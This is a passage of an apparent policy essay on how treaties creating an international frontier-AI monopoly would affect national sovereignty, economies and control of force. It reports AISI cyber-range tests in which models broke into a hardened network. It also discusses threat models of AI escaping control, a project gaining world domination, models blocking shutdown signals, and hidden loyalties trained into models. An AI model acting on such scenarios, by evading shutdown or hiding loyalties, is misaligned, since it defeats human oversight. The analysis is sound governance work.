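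Abecassis and colleagues fear something similar even without a monopoly, because if profits collect in a few foreign states, other governments may be unable to pay for the unemployment that automation causes. Intelsat for AGI would at least share some of the profits. Suppose it earned $100 billion in a year and paid all of it out. The Netherlands would receive about $1.9 billion if the eight smaller founders had equal stakes. India, if in good standing, would receive a little over $900 million, or about 60 cents per person. Malawi would receive around $40 million, nearly three times as much per person as India, because half of the 10% for countries in good standing is split equally among them. These sums would be new money for all three countries, but a modest return if AI had taken over much of their paid work.

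Forethought does not mention tax. The US taxes American companies' profits at a federal rate of 21%, and other governments mostly collect sales taxes on what their residents buy from those companies. Treaties commonly exempt international organisations from tax altogether. If this one were exempt, the US would receive $52 billion of $100 billion in profit as a shareholder, compared with at most $21 billion in federal corporate tax from a private developer. But it would also have provided 52% of the capital, which now comes from private investors. Whether American taxpayers would gain depends on whether frontier AI earns back its costs.

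### What industrial policy would remain

Governments have started to spend heavily on their own AI. By 2026, some 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, according to *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026). Kerry expects the June order to speed this up. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, when Kerry was acting US commerce secretary, led European customers to look for alternatives to American technology, and their distrust outlasted Washington's reforms.

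A treaty's threshold would determine how many of these projects it stopped. MIRI's low limit would stop many national language models. Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably not affect most current projects, but it could restrict the larger ones that Europe is planning. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 graphics chips, the kind used for AI. If each were as fast as an H100, Jupiter would need about sixteen months at full speed for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and several years at the speeds that developers achieve in practice. The EU plans to have five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. One of those could finish the same run in about four months at full speed, or ten at a more realistic pace.

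If European states signed Forethought's treaty, they would give up the ability to train models above the treaty's limit, which Europe does not yet have but is paying to acquire. The gigafactories would still be useful for running models, for science and for training below the limit. But the EU is not a founder, and only members may buy frontier chips, so France would first have to buy equity to keep its machines up to date.

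States would keep much of the rest of their industrial policy. They could subsidise power stations, train engineers, build services on top of the monopoly's models and decide where public offices may use them. Abecassis and colleagues think most domestic companies should be building such services anyway, since a shared model would save each of them from repeating the same expensive training. But their proposal would also let member companies adapt the shared model by training it further, which would be difficult under Forethought's proposal without the organisation's help because the weights would be encrypted.

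A monopoly would leave skilled researchers with fewer places to work. Of the hundred most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and Abecassis and colleagues hope that a well-funded project could bring many of them home. The figure slightly overstates those countries' strength, because it includes someone who left Toronto for California twenty years ago. Governments can compete for such people today, but under a monopoly frontier research would have one main employer, and the host countries would get the laboratories and the companies that form around them.

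### Open-weight models as a fallback

A government without a frontier developer can still download an open-weight model. The developer loses control of a model once its weights are published (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The US could not withdraw such a model from a British hospital that kept its own copy. The hospital would still need chips to run it, and most of those are American designs, but an order from Washington would not stop the chips it already had from working.

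The best open-weight models are fairly close to the frontier. In a November 2025 memo, Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at about three months for some abilities and more than six months overall. Most of an economy can tolerate that lag.

The fallback has other weaknesses. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, forbids most military uses. A developer can also stop publishing whenever it likes, and Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop once open models become dangerous enough. The same researchers note that even American start-ups increasingly use Chinese open models. A country that falls back on open weights may therefore depend on Chinese companies to keep releasing them. This dependence is milder than relying on a subscription, because the supplier can stop only future releases.

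Under a training ban, states could keep the open models they had already downloaded, but nobody outside the monopoly could train new ones above the threshold. Intelsat for AGI would let the organisation publish its own weights by a major decision, but the organisation would have strong reason to refuse, because once the weights were published, nobody could take them back from states that broke the rules. Outsiders would be left with models trained below 10²⁷ FLOP. More efficient methods would improve these models, but they would improve the monopoly's too, and the monopoly could also increase its computing power. If that power kept growing at its recent rate, a country using the best open model would soon be far behind, even if it had started level.

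MIRI's draft would be better for such a country in one respect: it would stop the AI gap between rich and poor states from widening, which neither of the other designs guarantees. The draft would halt frontier development for everyone, so a model three months behind when the treaty began would stay roughly three months behind. Nobody could improve that model much, because the draft also limits further training.

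All this assumes that China takes part. Forethought proposes starting without China and hoping it joins later. If Chinese companies kept training and publishing large models in the meantime, other countries could still fall back on those models, and Intelsat for AGI would not have a monopoly.

### Harms that cross borders

Open-weight models are a good fallback because they can be downloaded as files, but this also makes them hard to keep out. Customs officers can't stop a file at the border, and no government can order a foreign company not to publish one. The June order shows that even the United States faces this limit. Withdrawing Fable 5 did little to reduce any danger from the exploit that alarmed officials, because Kimi K2.7 could write the same code and came from a company outside the Commerce Department's authority. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, expected many Chinese systems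 to match Fable 5 within months, with fewer safeguards and beyond the reach of American export controls.

A monopoly could give states control that none of them has alone. If only one organisation could train frontier models, its members could decide together how thoroughly to test them and whether to publish the weights. In Krasner's terms, each state would give up some control over what happens at home and gain some over what arrives from abroad. States outside the organisation would also benefit, though they would have no vote. Malawi, for example, cannot on its own stop a dangerous model from reaching criminals who might use it against Malawian banks, and it gives up very little by promising not to train one.

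The gain is smaller if many of the harms come from models that already exist. A treaty signed today would not recall weights that companies have published, and criminals could go on using them for years. The gain also shrinks over time unless the organisation keeps lowering its threshold. It applies only to dangers that increase with the size of the training run, which excludes fraud, fake videos and cheap propaganda because they don't require anything close to a frontier model.

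The other gains are a vote and guaranteed access, and a state might get both without a monopoly. The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose would train its own competitive model without banning anyone else from doing so. Members would have guaranteed access, a share in decisions and the freedom to keep buying from American companies. The partnership would do little about dangerous models released elsewhere, but a government mainly worried about a repeat of June 2026 would lose less by joining it than by joining any of the three monopolies.

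That choice exists only if mid-sized countries can afford to keep up. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the cost of a leading training run grows 2.4-fold a year, which would bring it to roughly $40 billion by 2030. They suggest that clever research could reduce the cost, as it did for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Europe, Japan, Canada and South Korea could share the cost of a $40 billion run, but if a run costs a trillion dollars, as Forethought expects, they would probably have to join the US or forgo such runs.

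### How much of the economy runs on frontier AI

Nearly every judgement about economic control depends on how much countries come to rely on the best models. A country cut off from frontier AI would lose roughly the share of its output that uses frontier AI, multiplied by the fraction of that output it would lose by switching to the next best alternative. If 1% of output uses frontier models and older ones can do nine-tenths of the work, the loss is 0.1% of output. If 30% uses them and older ones can do only half the work, the loss is 15%, which would be a depression. A monopoly tends to raise both numbers, because its better models are used more widely and the alternatives become outdated.

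In June 2026 most countries were still near the low end. The Edge Singapore describes banks, law firms and government offices rushing to adopt the models, but these had been on sale for only three days when they were withdrawn. The nineteen days without them caused much alarm among foreign governments but no reported national economic damage.

The United States hosts the leading Western developers and most of the world's AI computing power. Under Intelsat for AGI, it would lose sole control over releases but keep the largest share of the money. If AI stays a modest industry, the US would give up little in exchange for other countries' capital and a secure supply of chips. If AI comes to run much of the American economy, five foreign governments would have a say in when Americans get better tools, and Congress would probably object. MIRI's draft would hurt the US more than any other country,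 because it would end the growth that American investors have already paid for.

The Netherlands has no frontier developer to lose. It buys foreign models, downloads others and has one real source of economic power, ASML. As a founder, it would gain a vote on releases and on the model's rules if the treaty included the founders' condition, but it would give up the chance of a European competitor above the threshold. Its $20 billion share of a trillion-dollar project would look like a poor investment if the country relied little on AI. But if it relied heavily on AI, the share might be the cheapest protection available, because the Dutch economy would depend on such a model whether or not the government had a vote.

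India can now buy American models unless Washington objects, in which case it can use Chinese or other open models. In good standing under Forethought's treaty, it would have a more formal promise of access, a small income and better protection from dangerous models made elsewhere. But it would no longer get improved open models to fall back on, and it would lose the right to buy the best chips. India could break the training ban and manage without good standing while AI remained a small part of its economy, but not if a third of its output ran on the monopoly's models. The members would then have influence over much more than training runs, because they may also withdraw good standing for "other aggressive action", which the treaty does not define. They might apply the phrase to a border clash, so an Indian government would have to consider the risk of losing access before sending troops.

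## Could governments still control force and protect their territory?

None of the three treaties would disband an army or a police force, but they could change how much protection a government gets from its forces. The classic theorists put control of force first among the parts of domestic sovereignty. An essay on E-International Relations credits Hobbes with the view that a sovereign state must hold the monopoly of violence in its territory. In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known version of this idea, defining the state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. His definition covers both authority ("legitimate") and control ("successfully").

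A monopoly on frontier AI would not change governments' authority over their police and soldiers. Indian police would still arrest people under Indian law, and Indian soldiers would still take orders from Delhi. Control is less certain because it depends on what others can do. If frontier AI becomes the best means of attack and defence, governments that cannot use it will keep their forces but lose some of the protection those forces provide.

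### Frontier models and network defence

This has begun to happen in computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, the hardest test network AISI had built, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak route for the models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute planted none in Zero Energy.

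Each model started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no login credentials. Its task was to recover the scrambled password of the account that administers the research department's computers (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI reported in April that the best model had completed a smaller and weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

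Some of the test conditions helped the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do. Automated security software was running, but no staff were watching for intruders, and AISI had disabled one of Windows' stronger protections because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they began with more access than AISI intended. Other conditions may have held the models back, such as the lack of internet access. AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

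OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models.

AISI tested attack, and most governments worry more about defence, but both start with finding a way in. A ministry with unrestricted access to GPT-6.2 Astra could test its own network for a few hundred dollars and close any route the model found. With only GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, the ministry would have found no way into Zero Energy and might have thought the network safe. That comparison exaggerates the effect of a few months' delay, because Sol is from OpenAI's cheaper line of models. AISI also notes that Sol might have succeeded with more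 time or different prompts.

Most governments do not control who gets this access. OpenAI offers the version with fewer refusals only to security users it has approved, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). British officials are exploring the use of frontier models to defend government networks, according to the official case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The two models it names, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, are both American. Under Intelsat for AGI, the Netherlands could vote on whether to release a model with such abilities, while India could only buy models the members had released.

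A state without frontier models is not defenceless yet. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that the attackers often use cheap open models and exploit weaknesses that are not new. Some of the benefits of AI-assisted defence also reach everyone. The NCSC's chief executive said that the Linux kernel project, whose software runs on most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Malawi can install those updates without a frontier model, but it would get no such help with software that its government commissioned for itself.

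### How an AI project could become a world government

A state with insecure networks may lose secrets or have its power grid shut down, but it still has soldiers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a much larger loss, in which the first project to build AGI becomes the effective government of the world. The argument has four steps.

1. Someone has to decide whose instructions the AGI follows. If its developers can make it obedient at all, the obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would settle unclear cases and could change the rules. The board would then control the AGI and the later systems that the AGI builds.

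2. AGI can do AI research, so it can help to build a better system, which can do the research faster still. Researchers call this feedback an intelligence explosion. If it is large enough, it soon produces superintelligence.

3. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.

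4. The project then decides what happens next. It could hand power back, for example by publishing the model weights, but nobody could make it do so.

Forethought calls the third step speculative and describes other possible outcomes. In one, progress meets bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. In another, the AI escapes human control and the board's wishes no longer matter. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, and says the chance that it would lead to world government depends on how fast, large and concentrated the explosion is.

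### Speed, scale and concentration

The faster AI advances, the larger the advantage a project gets from a given lead. Training computation has been growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so the frontier has been advancing by a factor of roughly 15 a year. At that rate, a six-month lead over the nearest rival gives a project about a fourfold advantage (the square root of 15). In Forethought's fast scenario, better algorithms alone bring a 100,000-fold improvement within a year, and the same lead would give about a 300-fold advantage.

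Nobody knows how such factors translate into military power. AISI's results suggest that the relationship may be uneven, since one model failed every time it tried to break into a small network and another, released a few months later, succeeded every time. But disarming a country would be far harder than that.

Scale means how long the rapid progress continues. If it stalls after six months, a rival that started six months late could reach the same level six months after the leader. The project's advantage would be temporary unless it used those months to stop the rival. It might break into many networks in that time, but equipping an army requires factories, and some weapons are hard to reach through a network. India, for example, can carry some of its nuclear weapons on submarines. To disarm India without bloodshed, the project would have to find the submarines, disable the missiles or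 win over the people who command them. A superintelligence with years to work on this might succeed, but one that stalled after six months probably would not.

Concentration means how far the project can get without outside help. Currently, no developer stays far ahead for long. AISI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in later tests, but all of those tests came before the large improvements that began with Mythos Preview.

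A monopoly would deliberately widen the project's lead. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to put it decisively ahead, while the treaty forbids everyone else to follow. It argues that a large lead would let the project slow down or pause at dangerous moments. A monopoly therefore makes the explosion more concentrated but could make it slower. Whether the danger rises or falls depends on whether the board uses its option to slow down or pause.

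Chip suppliers are the main outsiders who could hold such a project back. Belfield notes that only one to three companies worldwide carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas each of the civilian goods that nuclear suppliers control has at least six manufacturers. Forethought argues that a group of governments could include this whole supply chain, which would leave outsiders with little to withhold. But its own list of founders doesn't cover the whole chain, because it omits Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A Taiwanese refusal to supply chips would hurt the project if progress took years, but would have little effect within a few months, because the chips already installed would keep working.

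If AI progress is slow or rivals stay close to the leader, governments keep control of force much as they do now. Forethought expects other countries could preserve the balance of power by threatening war, or by withholding chip components until the leader shared its model weights. These threats would work less well against nine governments than against one. A country without the best models would have weaker defences and depend on a supplier for them, as it might for its economy, but its army could still inflict heavy losses on an invader.

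The monopoly designs also face different risks. Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC would build steadily more capable systems in one place, so Forethought's argument applies to it too. Under MIRI's draft, no lawful project would build AGI, and the danger would come from a government that cheated. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government has far more force and can take it over.

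### Control that depends on restraint

If the fast scenario came true and the project then left everyone alone, India would keep its embassies and its seat at the United Nations. No foreign inspector would give orders in Delhi. Parliament would pass laws, the police would enforce them, and customs officers would still search containers at the port of Mumbai. By Krasner's definitions, India might have all four kinds of sovereignty, but only because the project chose not to interfere.

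Krasner's scheme fits this case poorly because it treats the four kinds of sovereignty as separable. They are separable in Somalia or Taiwan, but a decisive advantage would make all four depend on one outside body at once. The scheme also covers breaches of sovereignty, such as an imposed minister or a border that nobody can police, and here there might be none. It lacks the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination. Pettit calls a person dominated if someone else could interfere in their choices at will, even if that never happens.

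Even small states would lose protection they have now. Malawi could not repel a determined attack by a great power today, yet it is still a sovereign state. An attacker now has to consider the burden of an occupation and the reaction of other powers, but in Forethought's scenario neither would be much of an obstacle. The change would be larger for strong states. India can now make an invasion ruinous for any attacker, and it would lose that ability. If one government seized the project, the other members would lose it too.

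The satellite states of the Cold War are the closest precedent. According to historyned.blog's *Was East Germany Ever Really a Country* (2016), the Soviet Union declared East Germany sovereign in 1955 while the Red Army still occupied it and few states outside the Eastern bloc recognised it. Its government had police, courts and soldiers, but it could not rely on them alone. Soviet tanks put down an uprising in 1953. During mass protests in 1989, Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and the government fell within weeks.

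Wendt and Friedheim (2011) hold in *Hierarchy under anarchy* that a state is sovereign to the extent that it has exclusive authority over its territory. East Germany did badly on that measure because it took orders from Moscow. A country beside an all-powerful but restrained AI project could do well, since the project might never give it orders, but its control of force would still be as conditional as East Germany's.

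The informal empire that *Hierarchy under anarchy* analyses was also expensive. Moscow kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers in East Germany, and in the end it was unwilling to use them. Automated forces might be cheaper to keep, and they would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd unless trained to refuse. A state that lost control of force to an AI project would therefore have less reason to expect the arrangement to collapse eventually.

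### Safeguards against a seizure of the project

Forethought wants several governments in charge so that no single country has this power. Its proposed safeguards are mostly aimed at the United States. Some would make the other founders physically able to stop a seizure, while others would only make a seizure illegal.

| Safeguard | What it creates | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights with a split key | Control | Any six of the nine founders |
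| Half the computing power outside the US | Control | The other founders that host it |
| Shutdown switches | Control | Leaders of all the founding states |
| Limits on the model's loyalties | A legal duty, and control if the training works | The members |
| An end date for the treaty | A legal duty | The members |
| A promise to respect outsiders' sovereignty | A legal duty | States in good standing |

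The split key favours the smaller founders. Together they would hold eight of the nine parts, so they could decrypt the weights without the US, while the US would need help from five of them to decrypt the weights. If the US seized its data centres while the model was switched off, it would have encrypted weights it could not use. The others could still run the model on their half of the chips, provided they had their own copies of the encrypted weights.

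A government planning a seizure would probably wait until the model was running, when the weights are normally decrypted. Both sides might then have the same model and half the project's chips each. The US would still be stronger because it could also use the chips in its private data centres, while the other half of the project would be spread among as many as eight governments.

The key also does not protect the knowledge needed to build the model, because American engineers would know how they had trained it. If the last run had taken three months on all the project's chips, the US could repeat it in about six months on its half, or sooner with private chips. In a fast enough intelligence explosion, the other founders could get far ahead in those six months, though the delay would matter less if progress were slower.

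The shutdown switches would work even while the model was running, which makes them the most valuable of these safeguards for a country such as the Netherlands. If an order from one leader were enough to trigger them, the Dutch prime minister could stop a seizure alone, but anyone who blackmailed or deceived one of the nine leaders could also stop the project. If the treaty required orders from several leaders, the US would have more time to disconnect the switches.

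The Zero Energy result also matters for how engineers should build these devices. A model that can break into a hardened network might be able to block a shutdown order that travels over one. A safer design would stop the machines unless the founders kept sending fresh permission, so that blocking the signal would shut the data centre down. The US could still try to rebuild the hardware without the device, but that would take time and the other founders might notice.

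These physical safeguards apply only to the project's own data centres. Shutting down the data centres would not disarm weapons that the AI had already helped to build, or delete a copy that someone had moved elsewhere. The founders would have to act before the advantage spread beyond the project, and they might disagree about whether a seizure was under way.

The limits on the model's loyalties could still work after a seizure, because they would be trained into the model. If training reliably produced a model with no loyalty to any single country or person, it would refuse to help conquer the other founders even if an American president seized it. But the members would only vote on a document, and a contracted company's engineers would do the training. A few of those engineers could give the model a hidden loyalty, or retrain it after a seizure so that it no longer refused. The members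 would need their own experts to examine the model and the training records, but Forethought's draft does not provide for any.

The end date gives the least protection in the scenario that worries Forethought most. The treaty requires a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI, on the reasoning that people will design a better one after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. If superintelligence came one year after AGI, the project could have a decisive advantage for four years before the deadline. A government that seized the project in that time could ignore the deadline. Forethought would also fix each country's share of the votes so that none could gain power by increasing its population, for instance with digital citizens. This protects the other members' votes only while the strongest member respects the results.

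Engineers could partly enforce the treaty's deadline by using chips that need regularly renewed licences. If the founders issued licences only up to the treaty's end date, and renewing them required six key-holders, the data centres would stop unless the members reached a new agreement. This would give every founder a reason to negotiate, but any country that relied on the models for its defence would be at risk if the talks failed.

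### What outsiders could rely on

India would hold no part of the key and no switch, but it would have a promise. Forethought words this as a commitment not to use AI or the capabilities that result from it "to violate any country's national sovereignty". Forethought includes the commitment because a government that expects a foreign AI project to rule the world might steal the weights, cut corners on safety to build its own AI faster, or bomb the data centres. If outsiders believed the promise, all of these would be less likely.

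The draft treaty gives states little reason to believe its promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. No court or outside body would judge whether members had kept that promise. It is also a benefit of good standing, so on a plain reading, a state that broke the training ban would lose it, although the UN Charter would still forbid an attack.

Forethought relies partly on the character of the members. It argues that democracies are less likely to slide into tyranny when several of them share control, and that excluding other countries loses relatively little. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens increases the number of people with a say by eight orders of magnitude, whereas going from hundreds of millions to the whole world adds only about one more. That number is a reasonable measure of how varied the decision-makers' values would be, but not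 of how safe the remaining billions would be. They would have no means of stopping the project if its members changed their minds, and democracies have conquered and ruled other peoples before.

Non-members would be better protected if they had some control over the project. The founders could, for example, give a group of them a few switches in the data centres outside the US, or require some non-members to consent before the project used its AI for military purposes. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power, but that is not a reason to exclude India or Brazil. The founders might still refuse, because each switch would give outsiders another way to stop the project.

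Without such a share, India would have to rely on its own forces. Before the project gained a decisive advantage, India could threaten to strike the data centres if the members broke their promise. Afterwards, it would still have a right to complain but could not force the members to act on its complaints.

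## Which objections concern authority and which concern control?

Governments that resist international control of AI usually appeal to sovereignty, but some fear losing a right (authority) and others fear losing an ability (control). Treaty designers need to know which fear a government has, because a veto might satisfy one that does not want to be overruled but would not help one that cannot get chips.

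Two imaginary cases help to separate these objections. Suppose a treaty gave a foreign body the legal right to forbid any large training run in India, but no inspectors, sanctions or off switches to enforce it. India could still train whatever it liked, so any objection that remains concerns authority. Now suppose India kept every legal right it has today but lost its chips, AI engineers and access to foreign models. Objections that apply in this case concern control. Many objections apply in both cases.

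Other complaints have nothing to do with sovereignty, because they would apply equally to a limit that India's own parliament passed and its own police enforced. One such complaint, that limits on training would delay new medicines, may still be a good reason to oppose a monopoly.

A treaty with no means of enforcement is an artificial example, since banks might refuse to finance an illegal training run even if nobody could stop it. But governments do object to international bodies with almost no power, and the United States has done so repeatedly.

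### The American rejection of global governance

In September 2025 the United Nations launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting at which governments, companies and researchers discuss AI. The day before the launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States was the only country to push back. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reads his statement as scepticism about voluntary agreements as well as UN rules.

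An annual discussion is about as close to a toothless treaty as real institutions come. The United States would have kept all its chips, companies and models, so its objection must concern authority, or a fear that the talks would one day produce a body with authority.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 objected that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. The worry about Chinese influence is about sovereignty because it concerns who gets to decide, whereas the objection to burdensome regulations would apply equally if Congress wrote them.

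Kratsios set out the position more fully in New Delhi in February 2026. His central line was "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that AI governance has to be local because it should fit the needs of particular people, and he warned other governments against international efforts that were either symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination". Self-determination is a right, and a state would lose part of it even under a treaty that could not be enforced.

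A few sentences later he defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". This is a standard of control, and a country with complete legal authority over AI but no computers would fail it. By the end of the speech he had combined control and authority in a single list of "sovereign infrastructure, sovereign data, sovereign models, and sovereign policies". A country has to acquire infrastructure and models, but it needs only authority to make a policy.

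The part of the speech about control is hard to use as an argument against a monopoly. Kratsios called complete self-sufficiency "unrealistic for any country" and urged governments to buy the best available technology while their own companies caught up. He offered them American loans, and volunteers to help install it. By his account, a country can depend on foreign suppliers and still have real AI sovereignty. It could then also keep that sovereignty while depending on an international organisation's models, provided the service was as good and as reliable.

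Kratsios would probably reply that his audience could choose between suppliers. He said that American firms succeed "in open competition", and a monopoly's customers would have no other supplier. That argument is stronger than self-determination for a country such as India, which has the right to train a frontier model but still buys American ones.

He also promised that American companies would build AI infrastructure for other countries and said "it's yours". That was not true of Anthropic's newest models, which foreign users lost access to in June, though it may be true of a data centre in Mumbai. Those users were still locked out on 25 June, when Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, spoke in Washington at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.

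IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Helberg offered "innovation sovereignty" as a better aim than building every layer of the technology at home. He defined it as the ability to contribute to "tomorrow's breakthroughs". This is a form of control, but it doesn't cover anything a country uses today. A country could have a high degree of innovation sovereignty even if Washington switched off the models it uses. But a training ban would sharply reduce that sovereignty, because researchers outside the monopoly could not build frontier systems.

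### Had Washington moved by September 2026?

On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said the Department of Justice would watch the technology instead. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

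Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that worries about losing control of AI were no reason to pause its development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he also said the United States wanted its allies to share the benefits.

American practice had changed a little more than American speeches. The United States had stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue in 2025, but a White House adviser spoke at its first full session in Geneva in July 2026. By the time of the General Assembly, the United States also had a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) lists among the developments to watch. Kratsios accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift toward global governance". Accepting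 dialogue and a bilateral agreement while opposing global governance is consistent if the objection is to authority, because two governments can exchange promises without putting anyone above them.

The White House wants authority over AI to stay in Washington, and was not defending a general freedom from government. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that earlier in September Trump had boasted of the "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" his administration already held over AI companies.

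Earlier American administrations were more willing to make international commitments on AI. CSIS notes that the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, and that the Biden administration led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. These commitments were weak, but the present administration objects even to weak ones. American sovereignty does not require this position, and a later president could reverse it.

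### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China supports international oversight of AI and uses the language of sovereignty to argue for it. At the Security Council in 2025, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers", by which he meant American controls on chip exports. China also wanted every nation to take part in AI governance, so that it would not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

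Export controls make it harder for China to train large models but do not remove its legal right to train them, so Ma's complaint about barriers concerns control. The complaint about a club concerns authority, and would apply even if the club could not enforce its rules.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based there. Its founding members include Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a remedy for "new historical injustice in AI" and promised developing countries training, cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) collects three experts' views of the organization.

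Experts disagree about what WAICO is for. Michael Caster, of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, connects it with "cyber sovereignty", China's principle that each state should govern digital technology within its borders as it chooses. He expects that principle to protect governments that control information. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly gives a name to projects China already runs with individual countries, and that members join for the technology.

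A member such as Belarus already claims full authority over its internet and would welcome an organisation that never questions that claim. It may also lack chips and trained staff. WAICO therefore offers governments both respect for their authority and help in gaining the control they lack, which is more attractive than either alone.

Neither the reported plans nor Xi's speech includes a right for WAICO to license or forbid training. China's commercial strategy also conflicts with a monopoly, which would have to keep its weights secret. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, describes that strategy in the CEIAS collection as an attempt to make open-weight models the world's default.

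At the Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, repeated China's position that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against an "us-vs.-them clique" and "digital hegemony". The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. Free choice would suffer in both imaginary cases. A toothless treaty could deny a state the right to choose, and a state cut off from foreign technology would keep that right but have no technology to choose from.

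### What the middle powers asked for

On 21 September 2026, the day before Trump's speech, leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

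Four of the nine founders in Forethought's plan signed: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed. The United States and China did not.

The signatories appear willing to give up some authority. An institution that verifies what developers are doing would need access to them, including on the signatories' own territory. But when a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call governments together, and they would presumably decide what to do. The statement gives no one a sole right to train models.

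Britain was not on the original list, but its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would use its leadership of the G20 in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission's representative in Geneva had asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The idea of outside authority is less alarming to the EU, whose members already accept being bound by one another's votes, than to Washington.

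France worries more about dependence. Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers, and he proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build open frontier models (정 (2026), *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, iNews24). He also wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses instead of relying on "a handful of private actors" (Xinhua (2026), *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*).

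Macron's remedies make sense only if the problem is control, although his word "vassal" suggests a loss of authority, because a vassal owed obedience. France already has the right to regulate or ban any model on its soil, and more chips would not enlarge that right.

India's leaders were also missing from the original list of signatories. Narendra Modi's request in June for access to American models was about control. India's long refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that it cares about authority as well, since Indian governments have called that treaty discriminatory. They could say the same of an AI treaty that lets only its members vote on who may train models.

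Developing countries often defend their authority in speeches but ask for control. CSIS found that many of their governments stressed sovereignty at the launch of the Global Dialogue in 2025, along with the right of states to shape a new UN scientific panel on AI. Western governments preferred independent experts. Before the Geneva session in July 2026, the UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions on what the Dialogue should cover. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A government like Malawi's would probably gain more from engineers and electricity than from a vote on rules for frontier models.

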